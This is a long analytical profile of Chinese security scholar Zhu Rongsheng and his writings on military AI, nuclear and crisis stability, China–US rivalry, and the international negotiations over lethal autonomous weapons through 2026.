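# Zhu Rongsheng on military AI, AI security governance and China–US dialogue

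## Zhu Rongsheng's career, his writings and the terms he uses

Zhu Rongsheng (朱荣生) is a Chinese scholar of international security who writes about military AI, meaning artificial intelligence used in weapons, intelligence, targeting and command. Most of his known work appeared between 2020 and 2024, much of it through the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He examines how AI could make conflict between major powers more likely, what rules states might accept for weapons that choose their own targets, and how China and the United States could discuss these risks and rules.

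Governments have debated such weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict particular arms, such as lasers designed to blind. Zhu writes about this debate mostly in Chinese and for policy readers. The institution where he works also runs unofficial talks with American experts.

### Posts and institutions

Almost everything public about Zhu's career comes from the author notes on his publications. The most detailed note is in a journal review by Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2023), *人工智能的国际安全挑战及其治理* ("The international security challenges of AI and their governance"). It gives his birth year as 1991, his home as Beijing and his position as postdoctoral researcher. Neither this note nor his other bylines name the university where he earned his doctorate.

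Zhu's earliest dated post is from December 2021, when *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨*, a CISS report on the militarisation of AI, listed him as an assistant researcher at the centre (Zhu 2021). In August 2022 the newspaper article *Building “AI for Good” Community with Shared Future* gave his post as postdoctoral fellow there (Zhu and Chen 2022). In January 2023 *致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治*, a CISS report on human control of weapons, listed him instead as a young researcher in the strategic planning department of Qiyuan Laboratory (启元实验室), a state AI laboratory in Beijing (Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su 2023).

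Eleven weeks later, another CISS report, *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向* (Zhu and Su, 2023), listed him only as a CISS invited expert. By April 2024, when *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024) discussed talks between China and the United States, he was a non-resident fellow. Both titles suggest a main job elsewhere, so he may have stayed at Qiyuan, but neither text mentions the laboratory.

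The traceable public record ends there, with no text of his from 2025 or 2026 and no statement of his current post. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a CISS collection from June 2026, has five authors, and Zhu is not among them. This is weak evidence that he has left CISS, since a non-resident fellow need not contribute to every volume.

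CISS has close ties to the government but is not part of it. Its founding chair is Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, according to the biography accompanying her *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*. The centre has worked on AI and national security since 2018 and sends government departments summaries of its talks with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, according to Xiao and Zhu. It also brings civilian and military scholars together. The nearly 30 participants at a forum it held in January 2026 included experts from China's National Defense University (CISS, 2026). The centre's two 2023 reports by Zhu and his co-authors name Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, as reviewing editor and Da Wei as the person who approved publication. Both are in-house policy papers, and nothing in them indicates outside peer review.

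University of Science and Technology Beijing's *北京科技大学与启元实验室2026年联合培养博士研究生招生简章* (2026), a notice for a joint doctoral programme, describes Qiyuan Laboratory as a national-level research institution and part of the state's "strategic scientific and technological force". Its doctoral students work directly on major national research tasks. An earlier notice, Qiyuan Lab's *启元实验室与各高校博士生联合培养项目情况简介* (2024), lists the fields as basic AI theory and methods, intelligent hardware and software, intelligent systems, and the evaluation and standards of intelligent technology.

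Neither notice mentions the armed forces. The military connection comes from an outside source, the 2025 China Brief article *Brain-Computer Interface Systems, Qiyuan Lab, and the PRC’s AI Push*. It identifies the laboratory's head as Liao Xiangke, a major general in the People's Liberation Army who also oversees the Tianhe supercomputers at the National University of Defense Technology. The laboratory's recruitment page lists a staff of 1,000 to 2,000, and Liao said in November 2024 that large language models were its main focus. China Brief infers that the laboratory has a prominent role in defence technology, partly from its mission statement and partly from Liao's position. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show what Zhu did in the planning department. He did work for a laboratory headed by a general for at least part of the time he was writing about restraint in military AI.

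Current Qiyuan staff also seldom disclose their employer on professional networking sites, according to the same article. This practice or a change of career could help to explain why public information about Zhu stops.

### Main texts

His principal publications, with one interview, run as follows. The English titles of the Chinese texts are translations.

- **2020:** "Why worry about AI's impact on international security?", with Chen Qi, in the magazine *People's Tribune* (人民论坛).
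- **December 2021:** "The challenges of AI militarisation and how China and the United States might respond together", a CISS report and the only text here that he wrote alone.
- **August 2022:** "A first look at the effectiveness and compliance risks of AI in military target recognition", with Chen Jiashu, Feng Ziwen and Chen Qi, in *Computer Engineering and Applications* (计算机工程与应用).
- **August 2022:** the "AI for Good" article, with Chen Qi, in *Science and Technology Daily*.
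- **January 2023:** "The alliance politics of 'human control' in the global governance of lethal autonomous weapons", a CISS report with Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Su Shi.
- **March 2023:** "Trends and new developments in the global security governance of AI", a CISS report with Su Shi, partly about the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands hosted that February.
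- **March 2023:** the journal review, with Feng Ziwen, Chen Qi and Chen Jin, in *Forum on Science and Technology in China* (中国科技论坛).
- **November 2023:** an interview on China's Global AI Governance Initiative, in which he worried that strong countries move first and set the rules for weaker ones.
- **April 2024:** "Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI", with Xiao Qian.

The first entry may have an earlier version. *Uncertainties*, a CISS research report that the centre listed in February 2020, has almost the same title, but the listing gives no author.

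Zhu's publication dates don't reliably show the order in which he wrote. The journal received the review in April 2022, almost a year before printing it, and the authors must have revised it later, because it covers diplomatic meetings up to August 2022. They probably wrote most of it before the January 2023 report, and the review's author note may have been out of date when it was published.

Chen Qi, Zhu's most frequent co-author, was a deputy director of CISS and a professor at Tsinghua. Qiao-Franco, who co-wrote the human-control study, was an assistant professor at Radboud University in the Netherlands and a senior researcher on the AutoNorms project at the University of Southern Denmark. Su Shi was an undergraduate in civil engineering at Chang'an University. The journal review's co-authors included Feng Ziwen of the City University of Macau and Chen Jin of Tsinghua's school of economics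 and management. The CISS reports don't identify who wrote which part, so a claim in a joint text should be attributed to all its authors.

The texts acknowledge two research grants. The 2021 report acknowledges project 2020M680492, on the international security challenges of AI and their governance, but does not name the funder. The two 2023 CISS reports and the journal review acknowledge grant 21CGJ012 from the National Social Science Fund, a state programme, for research on those challenges and the evolution of international norms.

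### The basic terms

Zhu usually calls his subject 人工智能军事化, "the militarisation of AI". The word 安全 (*anquan*), which recurs in his titles, means both safety and security, and he uses it in both senses. The security risks in his 2021 report include arms races between states and technical failures, such as image-recognition software that misidentifies people. English readers tend to assign these problems to separate fields, but in this usage "AI security governance" means rules and institutions for both.

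A *lethal autonomous weapon* can select and attack human targets without further human action. A drone that searched a valley, classified a figure as an enemy soldier and fired without anyone confirming the choice would qualify. States dispute the exact definition, which affects whether they think such weapons already exist. The United States cites systems such as the Phalanx gun, which helps crews aim at incoming fire, as evidence that autonomy can serve defence. The United States and its allies also hold that fully autonomous lethal weapons have not yet appeared, as Zhu and colleagues report in the January 2023 study.

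*Human control* is the role people must keep in decisions to use force. In practice, it could mean restricting a weapon to an area without civilians and keeping an operator who can call off an attack. In 2020, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed three kinds of control: limits on the weapon, limits on where it operates, and human supervision. The central dispute in the CCW talks is over how much human control states should be required to keep.

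*Strategic stability* exists between nuclear powers when they have little reason to strike first or engage in an arms race. It depends heavily on each side's confidence that enough of its missiles would survive an attack to hit back. Zhu's 2021 example is software that helps an enemy find missile silos, which would weaken that confidence.

*Crisis stability* is narrower and concerns the pressure to strike first during a confrontation. If a government in a standoff believes that its opponent's AI has located its missiles, it can launch them or risk losing them. In their journal review, Zhu and colleagues describe this choice, between firing first and accepting defeat, as a possible result of better AI surveillance.

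In a *security dilemma*, one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they all arm and all become less secure. Zhu takes the idea from the political scientists John Herz, Robert Jervis and Tang Shiping. He adds that offensive weapons and misread intentions make the dilemma worse. In one version, which the journal review relays, Washington sees China's progress in AI as a threat and tries to restrain it, and Beijing concludes that it must move faster to withstand the pressure.

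*Track-two dialogue* means unofficial talks between experts and former officials, whose results may reach governments. CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records four meetings on AI risks between Chinese and European experts, which CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue held in 2024 and 2025. Participants can explore a proposal without committing a government to it, which is useful when official channels are blocked, but any agreement they reach binds nobody.

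### Separating reported views from his own

The journal review is the easiest of these texts to misquote, because a sentence taken from its summary of existing views could make Zhu look like an alarmist or a sceptic. Zhu and colleagues write in the introduction that they aim to sort existing views on governance and the assumptions behind them, and that they are not proposing a theoretical framework. In the first half, they set out four positions. Three are that AI stimulates arms races, that it undermines crisis stability and that it deepens rivalry between great powers. The fourth is that people overestimate the danger, because cautious armies will be slow to trust the technology.

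The Chinese wording usually shows whose claim it is. 有观点认为 ("there is a view that") and 有研究认为 ("some research holds") introduce other people's arguments, while 本文认为 ("this article holds") introduces the authors' own. They use 本文认为 for the modest claim that several routes towards international rules are developing at once and influencing one another, so no single proposal can dominate in the short term.

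In places, however, the literature survey mixes the authors' own judgements with the views it reports. In the discussion of crisis stability, the authors dismiss American assurances about nuclear command as weak signals, since the US Air Force is adding AI to aircraft that can carry nuclear bombs, but they do not mark this judgement as their own.

The 2021 report is the safest source for Zhu's personal opinions because he signed it alone. Even there, he introduces the general risks as trends that many analysts accept. His own views are clearer in the second half, where he states in the headings that the United States misreads China's intentions. For the January 2023 study, Zhu and two co-authors interviewed delegates and sat in on meetings, so the findings are first-hand but not Zhu's alone.

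The newspaper article is advocacy. Zhu and Chen call China "a responsible power", credit its leaders with vital leadership and end with an appeal for "a community with a shared future for mankind", a Chinese foreign policy slogan. The same slogan appears near the end of the journal review. An outsider cannot tell how much of this is conviction and how much is the convention of Chinese policy writing.

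The references need checking too. The 2021 report places the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at George Washington University, but it belongs to Georgetown. The report also describes Ashton Carter as defence secretary in January 2021, four years after he left the post, although the headline of the article it cites calls him a former head of the department. A third error matters more because an argument depends on it. To support the claim that AI can help to find nuclear missile silos, Zhu cites a study of software that searched for Chinese surface-to-air missile sites. Finding those sites does not show that the same method would find a silo, let alone a mobile missile.

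## His account of the dangers of military AI and of US–China rivalry

Zhu gives his fullest account of these dangers in his 2021 report. He begins with four dangers that could follow from any country's military AI, then argues that competition in AI is deepening the security dilemma between China and the United States. The 2023 journal review covers both subjects again and devotes much more space to doubters' views.

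### Four general dangers

AI may favour the attacker. Zhu expects it to improve reconnaissance and target recognition and make strikes more effective, and he worries about cheap, stealthy drones that could hit important military sites. AI may also recommend moves that no human opponent would expect. Such moves can win battles, but they make it harder for the other side to judge its enemy's intentions.

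The technology may also spread to more states and to armed groups. Zhu measures this mainly by drones. He counts at least 90 countries and non-state groups with unarmed drones, and 155 companies in 33 countries that make counter-drone systems. His examples of misuse are an Islamic State drone attack in northern Iraq in 2016 and the attack on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in August 2018. He offers no evidence that AI guided the aircraft in either case, so the examples support only the weaker claim that cheap drones have spread.

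Zhu gives both sides of the argument over whether autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war, which require armies to distinguish fighters from civilians. The United States told the CCW talks that such weapons could strike more precisely and so spare civilians. Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield argued in 2008 that they could not tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, or judge what a person intended. A machine might kill a civilian who had picked up a gun with no plan to use it. The field has changed a great deal since then, which weakens Sharkey's point about recognition more than his point about intention.

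AI can also fail. Zhu's example is Google software that labelled Black people as apes. He reasons that biased training data could likewise lead a military system to give commanders bad advice, and he considers AI-assisted cyberattacks on nuclear command systems more dangerous still. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, gives a military example from 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was false. That system did not use machine learning, but an officer who trusted an AI warning system too much might not overrule it. Engineers would also have to train such a system on simulated attacks, because no large record of real ones exists.

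Targeting software raises both the legal and the technical problem, and Zhu addressed it in the August 2022 paper on target recognition. He and one of his co-authors, Chen Jiashu, a master's student in computer science, had presented the topic at a workshop that May, where Zhu spoke about the challenges to international security and norms (CISS 2022). The paper's title pairs effectiveness with compliance, but software can be effective without being compliant. It may reliably recognise a rifle and still be unable to determine whether the person holding it means to fight.

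### How better detection could add pressure to strike first

AI that reveals where a country's missiles are makes that country less confident that it could retaliate, and so could push it to fire first in a crisis. The same AI could also embolden the stronger side, which may believe its sensors will always keep those missiles under threat, and so take more risks with shows of force.

In their journal review, *International Security Challenges and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2023) add that the weaker side could also attack the enemy's sensors or deceive the software behind them. This would help protect its missiles but make its behaviour harder to predict.

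In 2021 Zhu named RAND, an American think tank, as the source of the choice between firing first and losing, but his footnote cites other works. The journal review cites a suitable RAND source, Geist and Lohn's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), which held that perceived capabilities matter to deterrence whether or not they exist. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) summarised the concern that countries might take drastic steps if better analysis of intelligence convinced them that their nuclear forces were vulnerable.

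Zhu's weakest piece of evidence is a study of Chinese air-defence sites, which he cites for finding missile silos. If fear is enough, his argument can hold without it, because he has to show only that governments believe the software works, not that it does. He offers little evidence of that belief. Silos are also a poor example, because they do not move and their main protection is concrete. Mobile launchers and submarines depend far more on staying hidden.

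Better and more direct evidence for Zhu's point was available when he made it. Three years earlier, in June 2018, Reuters had reported on a secret Pentagon programme to find hidden nuclear missiles with AI. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025) cite that report in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The impact of US military AI on China–US strategic stability").

Zhu and colleagues also report the opposite argument, that better detection through AI can strengthen deterrence, because a government that sees its rival more clearly has less reason to assume the worst. AI could also help inspectors monitor nuclear sites, and a country that learned its silos were easy to locate could reinforce them. For the claim about locating silos, the review cites the same study of air-defence sites, so two of Zhu's texts misapply one source to support opposite conclusions.

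The most direct challenge comes from two other Chinese scholars. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The impact of AI on the form of war and its strategic significance"), conclude that AI barely affects nuclear stability. Their reasons are physical:

- Drones with conventional warheads cannot destroy hardened silos.
- Drones would struggle to find every launcher hidden in mountain tunnels deep inside a large country.
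- A limited number of underwater drones could not track and sink every missile submarine in the open ocean.
- Software cannot analyse a signal that the sensors never received.

Jia and Wang go further and argue that AI makes war between great powers less likely. Swarms of cheap drones would threaten the airfields, radars and aircraft carriers that both militaries depend on, so each side would have more to lose from a conventional war. But Jia and Wang allow for one route to nuclear escalation, in which an American underwater drone sent to follow China's attack submarines could look to Beijing like a threat to its nuclear-armed submarines.

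Zhu's report came out a year later and does not cite them. Horowitz, however, reaches a similar view of the physical obstacles. After finding a mobile launcher, an attacker must pass on its position and get a weapon there before the launcher drives away, and must do this for all the launchers at once. Tracking submarines would take vast numbers of sensors, better batteries and better underwater communications. Horowitz adds that the risk would grow if AI and these other technologies advanced faster than most experts assumed.

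These objections work well against the idea that AI makes a successful first strike possible, but less well against Zhu's concern about a frightened government. An attacker has to find nearly every missile, whereas a defender in a crisis can be frightened just by doubting that enough will survive. Horowitz treats that doubt as the deciding factor, arguing that the more confident a state is in its ability to retaliate, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI. Ding and Jiang think China has reason for doubt. They argue that AI is improving American strike weapons and missile defences while making Chinese missiles easier to find, and a small surviving force deters less if the enemy might shoot it down.

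### The security dilemma between China and the United States

Zhu argues that AI competition deepens the security dilemma in four ways, the first of which is by speeding up combat. Militaries often describe combat as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. Zhu takes the term "hyperwar" (极速战) from a 2020 opinion article by John Allen and Darrell West, who argued that AI would shrink the time for human decisions in this loop almost to nothing. In a confrontation in the South China Sea, Washington and Beijing might not have time to work out what was happening. Each side hands more of the loop to machines because it fears being slower, and the crisis escalates faster than people can react.

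His main evidence is a RAND war game. By his account, it simulated a crisis in East Asia in which China and the United States had deployed large numbers of uncrewed systems, and poor communication and the speed of events led to a local war that neither side could control. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, supports his central point that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. But RAND called the work exploratory and recommended more games. The game was also about conventional conflict, so it is not evidence for the nuclear danger.

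Zhu leaves out findings that complicate his account. The players set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve, so some of the danger came from people who used automation as a threat. RAND also suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. He omits another RAND suggestion that would have strengthened his case, that machines will probably be worse at reading human signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis.

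American analysts share the concern. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS 2024) proposed measures to prevent incidents between uncrewed systems that might inflame tensions with China. Breaking Defense describes a later war game set in the South China Sea in which both sides had large uncrewed forces.

Faster machines can also give people more time, however. Horowitz points out that software that detects a missile launch sooner gives leaders longer to think. Encounters with drones can also end without escalation. Zhu and Su open their March 2023 report with the collision of a Russian fighter and an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea that month, which they take as a sign that crewed and uncrewed aircraft will meet more often. The drone crashed, but the two countries did not go to war, and the absence of a pilot on board may have made restraint easier.

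Zhu also accuses the United States of putting AI on dangerous offensive weapons while promising to keep machines out of nuclear launch decisions. His examples are the F-35 fighter and the nuclear-capable B-2 bomber. The B-2 claim rests on two press articles, from the *National Interest* and Fox News, and he cites no budget or Air Force document. Even if the articles are right, software that helps a crew aim or coordinate with drones does not decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. His complaint is fairer as a point about trust, because Beijing cannot easily tell how much the software does.

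The same problem affects the B-2's successor, the B-21. Ding and Jiang write that the United States plans both a crewed and an uncrewed version, and that an uncrewed nuclear strike cannot be ruled out. According to Horowitz, Washington decided against an uncrewed nuclear bomber. He quotes the general who led Air Force Global Strike Command in 2016 as wanting a "man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions.

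Zhu's report includes a better example of the dilemma in the same passage. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would not give machines the authority to kill, but might have to reconsider if China or Russia did. One side's restraint then depends on its guess about the other, and Zhu could have built this part of his argument around Work's remark.

In the third part, Zhu argues that Washington wrongly sees China as trying to overturn the international order. He cites Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, who wrote that Americans misread military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. He also cites work by CSET, the Georgetown research centre, to dispute the assumption that China's large stores of data guarantee it a lead. He concludes that the United States could win technological leadership but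 end up less secure.

American officials may overrate how well military-civil fusion works, but their fear of its military purpose has a basis. In a survey of Chinese writing on AI and nuclear weapons, the European Leadership Network (2023) describes the policy as a long-standing way to bring AI into China's armed forces. It lists command and control, decision-making and autonomous nuclear weapons systems among China's military interests in AI.

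In the last part, on technology restrictions, Zhu accuses Washington of cutting ties with China without a sound policy and calls the results political "farces". The Pentagon banned drones from China's DJI in 2018 and the Interior Department followed in 2020, although American users relied on them. He then cites a June 2021 press report that Pentagon tests had found no malicious code. He does not mention that the Pentagon disowned that finding in July and called DJI's products a potential threat to national security.

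His other example has a firmer basis. The Commerce Department planned to put AI technologies on an export-control list, American industry objected, and in September 2021 an acting official refused to give Congress the list, which was by then three years late. Zhu concludes that the United States feels insecure if it does nothing and has to retreat if it acts in haste. This may describe American policy in 2021, but one government's indecision is not a security dilemma. His conclusion is also dated, because in October 2022 Washington restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, a far more serious measure than either of his examples.

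The journal review gives the economic case against such restrictions. It cites a study of scientific publications which found that the United States would lose a large share of its research output if it ended cooperation with China. The review adds that China would suffer too. This objection is more persuasive than the story about drones, although a government might still accept the loss for the sake of security.

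### What the argument leaves out about China

Of the four parts, only the one about speed applies equally to both countries. In the other three, Zhu criticises the United States. He gives figures for the Pentagon's spending on AI, which rose from about $600 million in 2016 to $927 million in 2020, but none for China's. He names China once, as one of six countries investing in military AI, and does not examine its programmes. He relies on a Chinese government report for the claim that China's nuclear forces are safe and reliable. A security dilemma involves two sides that fear each other, but he describes only the behaviour of the United States.

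Zhu could have drawn on published work about China's military AI. Kania (2020), writing for the Brookings Institution, found that fear of falling behind the United States helped to drive Chinese military AI, and quoted a 2019 Chinese defence white paper on the risk of "technology surprise". Kania's finding fits Zhu's theory well, and he cites another work by Kania. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* drew on 59 Chinese-language articles from 2020 to 2022 by defence experts on the obstacles to their own military's use of AI.

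Chinese military researchers were also working on the technology whose risks Zhu studied in 2022. The Jamestown Foundation's *Giving Precision Munitions Eyes and a Brain* describes how they sought to build target recognition into guided weapons and compared their results with what they believed the United States had achieved.

Later Chinese writers have been more open about China's side of the competition. Ding and Jiang blame Washington as firmly as Zhu does, but they also list China's responses, including the DF-41 and DF-17 missiles, anti-submarine technology and electronic warfare, and recommend that China use AI to improve its weapons. They present all this as a reaction to American pressure. American planners can justify their own actions as a reaction to China, and this reasoning on both sides sustains a security dilemma.

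Qi Haotian (2026), of Peking University, raises a deeper objection in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*. Qi writes that both militaries have already integrated AI widely into weapons and support systems, and that their predicament "is not simply a 'security dilemma'", because each wants to use AI to gain an advantage as well as to protect itself. If Qi is right, clearing up misunderstandings would help less than Zhu expects, since part of the fear is justified.

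### Four schools and the shortage of evidence

The journal review sorts the debate into four schools. The first expects an arms race and points to the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, in which Azerbaijan used drones to gain the advantage after its ground attack stalled. In this view, other governments may buy similar weapons, and some may drop safety tests to keep up. The second school expects crises to become less stable, both for the reasons in Zhu's nuclear argument and because an enemy could poison a system's training data. The third stresses great-power rivalry and fears that competition over technology and values will split the world into hostile blocs. The fourth disagrees with the third, arguing that Chinese and American research is too closely connected to separate safely.

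The sceptics of the fourth school point to slow military approvals. In one American example, filing an application took two weeks, sharing the data needed for approval took six months, and persuading other departments to run the system took another six to twelve months. Software updates then added several more months. Zhu had mentioned this view in one sentence in 2021, citing a news story about Google's image software. In the review, he and his co-authors concede that institutional caution weakens the claim that AI will upset strategic stability.

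They conclude that the schools are unlikely to settle their differences soon, because most of the arguments come from theory rather than empirical research. The same criticism applies to Zhu's 2021 report, which relies heavily on one war game, an opinion article and press reports.

Researchers have since begun to fill the gap. *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis simulations that the Center for Strategic and International Studies ran as a randomised trial in early 2023. The players had at least ten years of experience in national security, and the organisers varied what the players knew about a rival's use of AI. This design can separate the effect of AI from the habits of particular players, which a single game cannot do.

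Evidence from actual operations counts against the fourth school, at least in conventional war. Ding and Jiang cite a 2024 investigation of Lavender, an Israeli system that identified suspected targets in Gaza. Its operators said they did little more than approve its choices. An army under pressure had trusted the software quickly, and perhaps too much. This fits Horowitz's argument that people tend to overtrust a new technology early on, then trust it too little after failures, and judge it accurately only with experience.

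Nuclear forces may be different, since their commanders have stronger reasons to keep control. Horowitz finds no empirical evidence yet that could settle how AI affects nuclear stability. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) used AI players in a war game between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. They conclude that nobody yet knows where AI escalation comes from.

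## His views on autonomous weapons and international rules for AI

The January 2023 study of human control is the closest Zhu has come to fieldwork. Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su read governments' submissions to the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons, held 21 interviews with members of national delegations and sat in on six of its meetings. They wanted to know why governments that say people should control weapons cannot agree on what that control requires.

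### Two coalitions and three explanations

The United States leads a coalition of rich countries that wants voluntary standards. American diplomats at first used the term "human judgment" rather than "human control", and argued in 2018 that no single level of judgment suits every situation. They gradually accepted "human control" as campaigners and developing countries pressed for a ban. In June 2021 the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and Japan submitted their first joint paper. In March 2022 the same five and South Korea proposed "good practices": people would supervise a weapon from development to use, operators would receive training, and the weapon would have to comply with the laws of war.

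Thirteen developing states want a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. Costa Rica, Panama, Peru, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay started this coalition in June 2021, after losing patience with the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc whose members could not agree on a common position. Ten states proposed a new CCW protocol in July 2022, and the group had grown to thirteen by December. It wants to ban the development, trade, deployment and use of lethal autonomous weapons, and to set clear legal requirements that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable and explainable.

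Zhu and his co-authors attribute the split partly to differences in research capacity. Rich countries have spent heavily on military automation since the 1970s and expect it to bring faster intelligence, more precise strikes and fewer casualties among their own troops. Soldiers are also expensive, and ageing societies may run short of them. Countries without the data, money or equipment to compete have more reason to want a treaty that restrains everyone.

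Negotiating resources also matter. At the meetings the authors observed, some poorer countries sent a single delegate or an intern, and some missed whole discussions. A delegation that small will struggle to say how much human control is enough, but a ban is simpler to demand. Campaign groups help make up for the shortage of resources, and some governments appoint campaigners as advisers to their delegations. The authors quote Article 36, a British campaign group, for the general claim that poorer countries attend and speak less, but their footnote cites the group's paper on Britain's policy on killer robots.

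Their last explanation is historical. The United States, Britain and France tested nuclear weapons in the South Pacific, and in 2017 a Russian general praised the performance of more than 200 weapons that Russia had tested in Syria. Palestine's delegation told the expert group that rich countries would develop autonomous weapons and then test and use them elsewhere. These examples fit the coalition badly, because none of its thirteen members is a South Pacific island state and Russia does not belong to the American-led group. Kazakhstan, a coalition member, would have been a much better example, because the Soviet Union tested hundreds of nuclear weapons there.

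The interviews are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. The study cites only two, from 25 and 27 April 2017, more than four years before either coalition submitted a joint paper. Unless the dates are misprints, those officials could have described a general resentment of rich countries, but could not have explained why these thirteen states came together.

Most developing countries share the same disadvantages and did not join. Wealth alone doesn't explain the divide either. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Ireland, Belgium and Austria were among the countries that wanted rules at a CCW conference in November 2026, while Turkey resisted binding ones. Turkey makes and exports armed drones. Research capacity therefore looks like the best of the three explanations, if it means having an arms industry to protect rather than being rich.

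### China's narrow version of a ban

China belongs to neither coalition. The study covers China only by mentioning a Chinese position paper from December 2021, which called for accountability and operator training.

*Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, including Qiao-Franco, 2023) describes China's support for a ban as "qualified" because China defines the weapons narrowly. China's 2018 paper to the expert group listed five essential features: the weapon must be lethal, operate without human involvement throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill regardless of conditions or targets, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone with a working recall button would fall outside this definition. Few armies would want a weapon they could not stop, so China would give up very little by supporting a ban.

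Bode and colleagues think China worries less about machines escaping control than about a technologically stronger United States. They saw no great urgency from the Chinese delegation at the expert meetings. Meanwhile, Chinese companies make loitering munitions, which circle an area before attacking, and some models can reportedly find and identify targets themselves. China has written ethics rules for civilian AI, but Bode and colleagues leave open whether these will influence its armed forces. On China's ambition to lead in AI, they cite a 2022 article by Qiao-Franco and Zhu about the country's AI ethics policy.

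China's official position has changed little. Sun Xiaobo, the head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, told a UN committee in October 2026 that weapons should remain under human control and that people must bear final responsibility, Xinhua reported. Sun did not say what a person would have to do to exercise that control.

### The forecast and the talks of 2026

Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su expected that a new protocol might emerge but was unlikely to impose strict human control. They used the CCW protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent. They saw it as a limited victory for morality over power politics, since an army could still use a powerful laser against a satellite. They doubted that this success made a full ban on autonomous weapons likely, especially as rivalry between states grew.

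In September 2026, American and Russian diplomats removed several safeguards from the expert group's text on the last day of talks. According to Tan (谭, 2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a Xinhua report based on the *Washington Post*, these included requirements that systems operate predictably and reliably, and that people review targets chosen by AI before a strike. The second requirement is close to the core of human control. The United States and Russia had each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

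The CCW's review conference in November was supposed to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account, though Løvold supports a treaty. A clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". Between about 2 and 3:30 a.m. on the last night, the draft lost its reference to an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", and "negotiate" became "elaborate". *Killer robots* (NPR, 2026) explains that the eventual rules could be binding or optional. The expert group will report in 2028.

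The pessimistic half of the forecast has held up well, since diplomats weakened the proposed requirement for human control before there was any protocol to put it in. The other half is still undecided. But the study did not predict who would do most to stop a treaty. It presents the United States and its allies as the main opponents, and mentions Russia only for its weapons tests in Syria.

They also overlook the CCW's rule that decisions need consensus. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against. Differences in wealth and experience may explain why countries disagree, but not why such a small minority can prevail.

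### Three routes to rules

In the 2023 journal review, Zhu and colleagues describe three possible sources of rules beyond the CCW: restraint among great powers, a ban led by campaigners, and norms set by technical experts.

Supporters of great-power restraint draw on earlier arms control. Greg Allen, an American analyst, pointed to the US decision in 1969 to stop developing offensive biological weapons, which it could do because its nuclear forces deterred attack. Others would allow short-range defensive autonomous weapons with little ammunition but ban long-range ones. Zhu and colleagues want the major AI powers to agree on minimum limits soon. They also warn that making AI weapons safer could give leaders more confidence in using them and so encourage an arms race.

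Zhu and colleagues doubt that engineers will stay united in refusing to build weapons, because nationalism and money will draw some of them into military work. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video for the Pentagon, and the company decided not to renew the contract. Zhu and colleagues were right that the protest had limited effect, as Bode and colleagues found that such protests had not fundamentally disrupted cooperation between American technology companies and the armed forces.

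Campaigners hope to repeat the success of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, and some of the people who worked for that treaty now lead the campaign against killer robots. Zhu and colleagues give three reasons for caution:

- Everyone knows what a landmine is, but governments dispute what counts as an autonomous weapon.
- Autonomous weapons are militarily more useful than mines, so governments will fight harder to keep them.
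- Photographs and casualty figures turned the public against mines. No comparable evidence shows that autonomous weapons have caused a humanitarian disaster.

Campaigners say that autonomous weapons are already causing harm. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, said after the November conference that armies were already deploying the technology, including AI that helps to select targets. Other campaigners say that armies have tested or used killer robots in Ukraine and Gaza. But proof is harder to obtain than it was for mines, because the wreckage of a drone strike does not show whether a person chose the target. A UN panel suggested in 2021 that Turkish Kargu-2 drones had hunted down fighters in Libya without direct human control, but the manufacturer said the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button.

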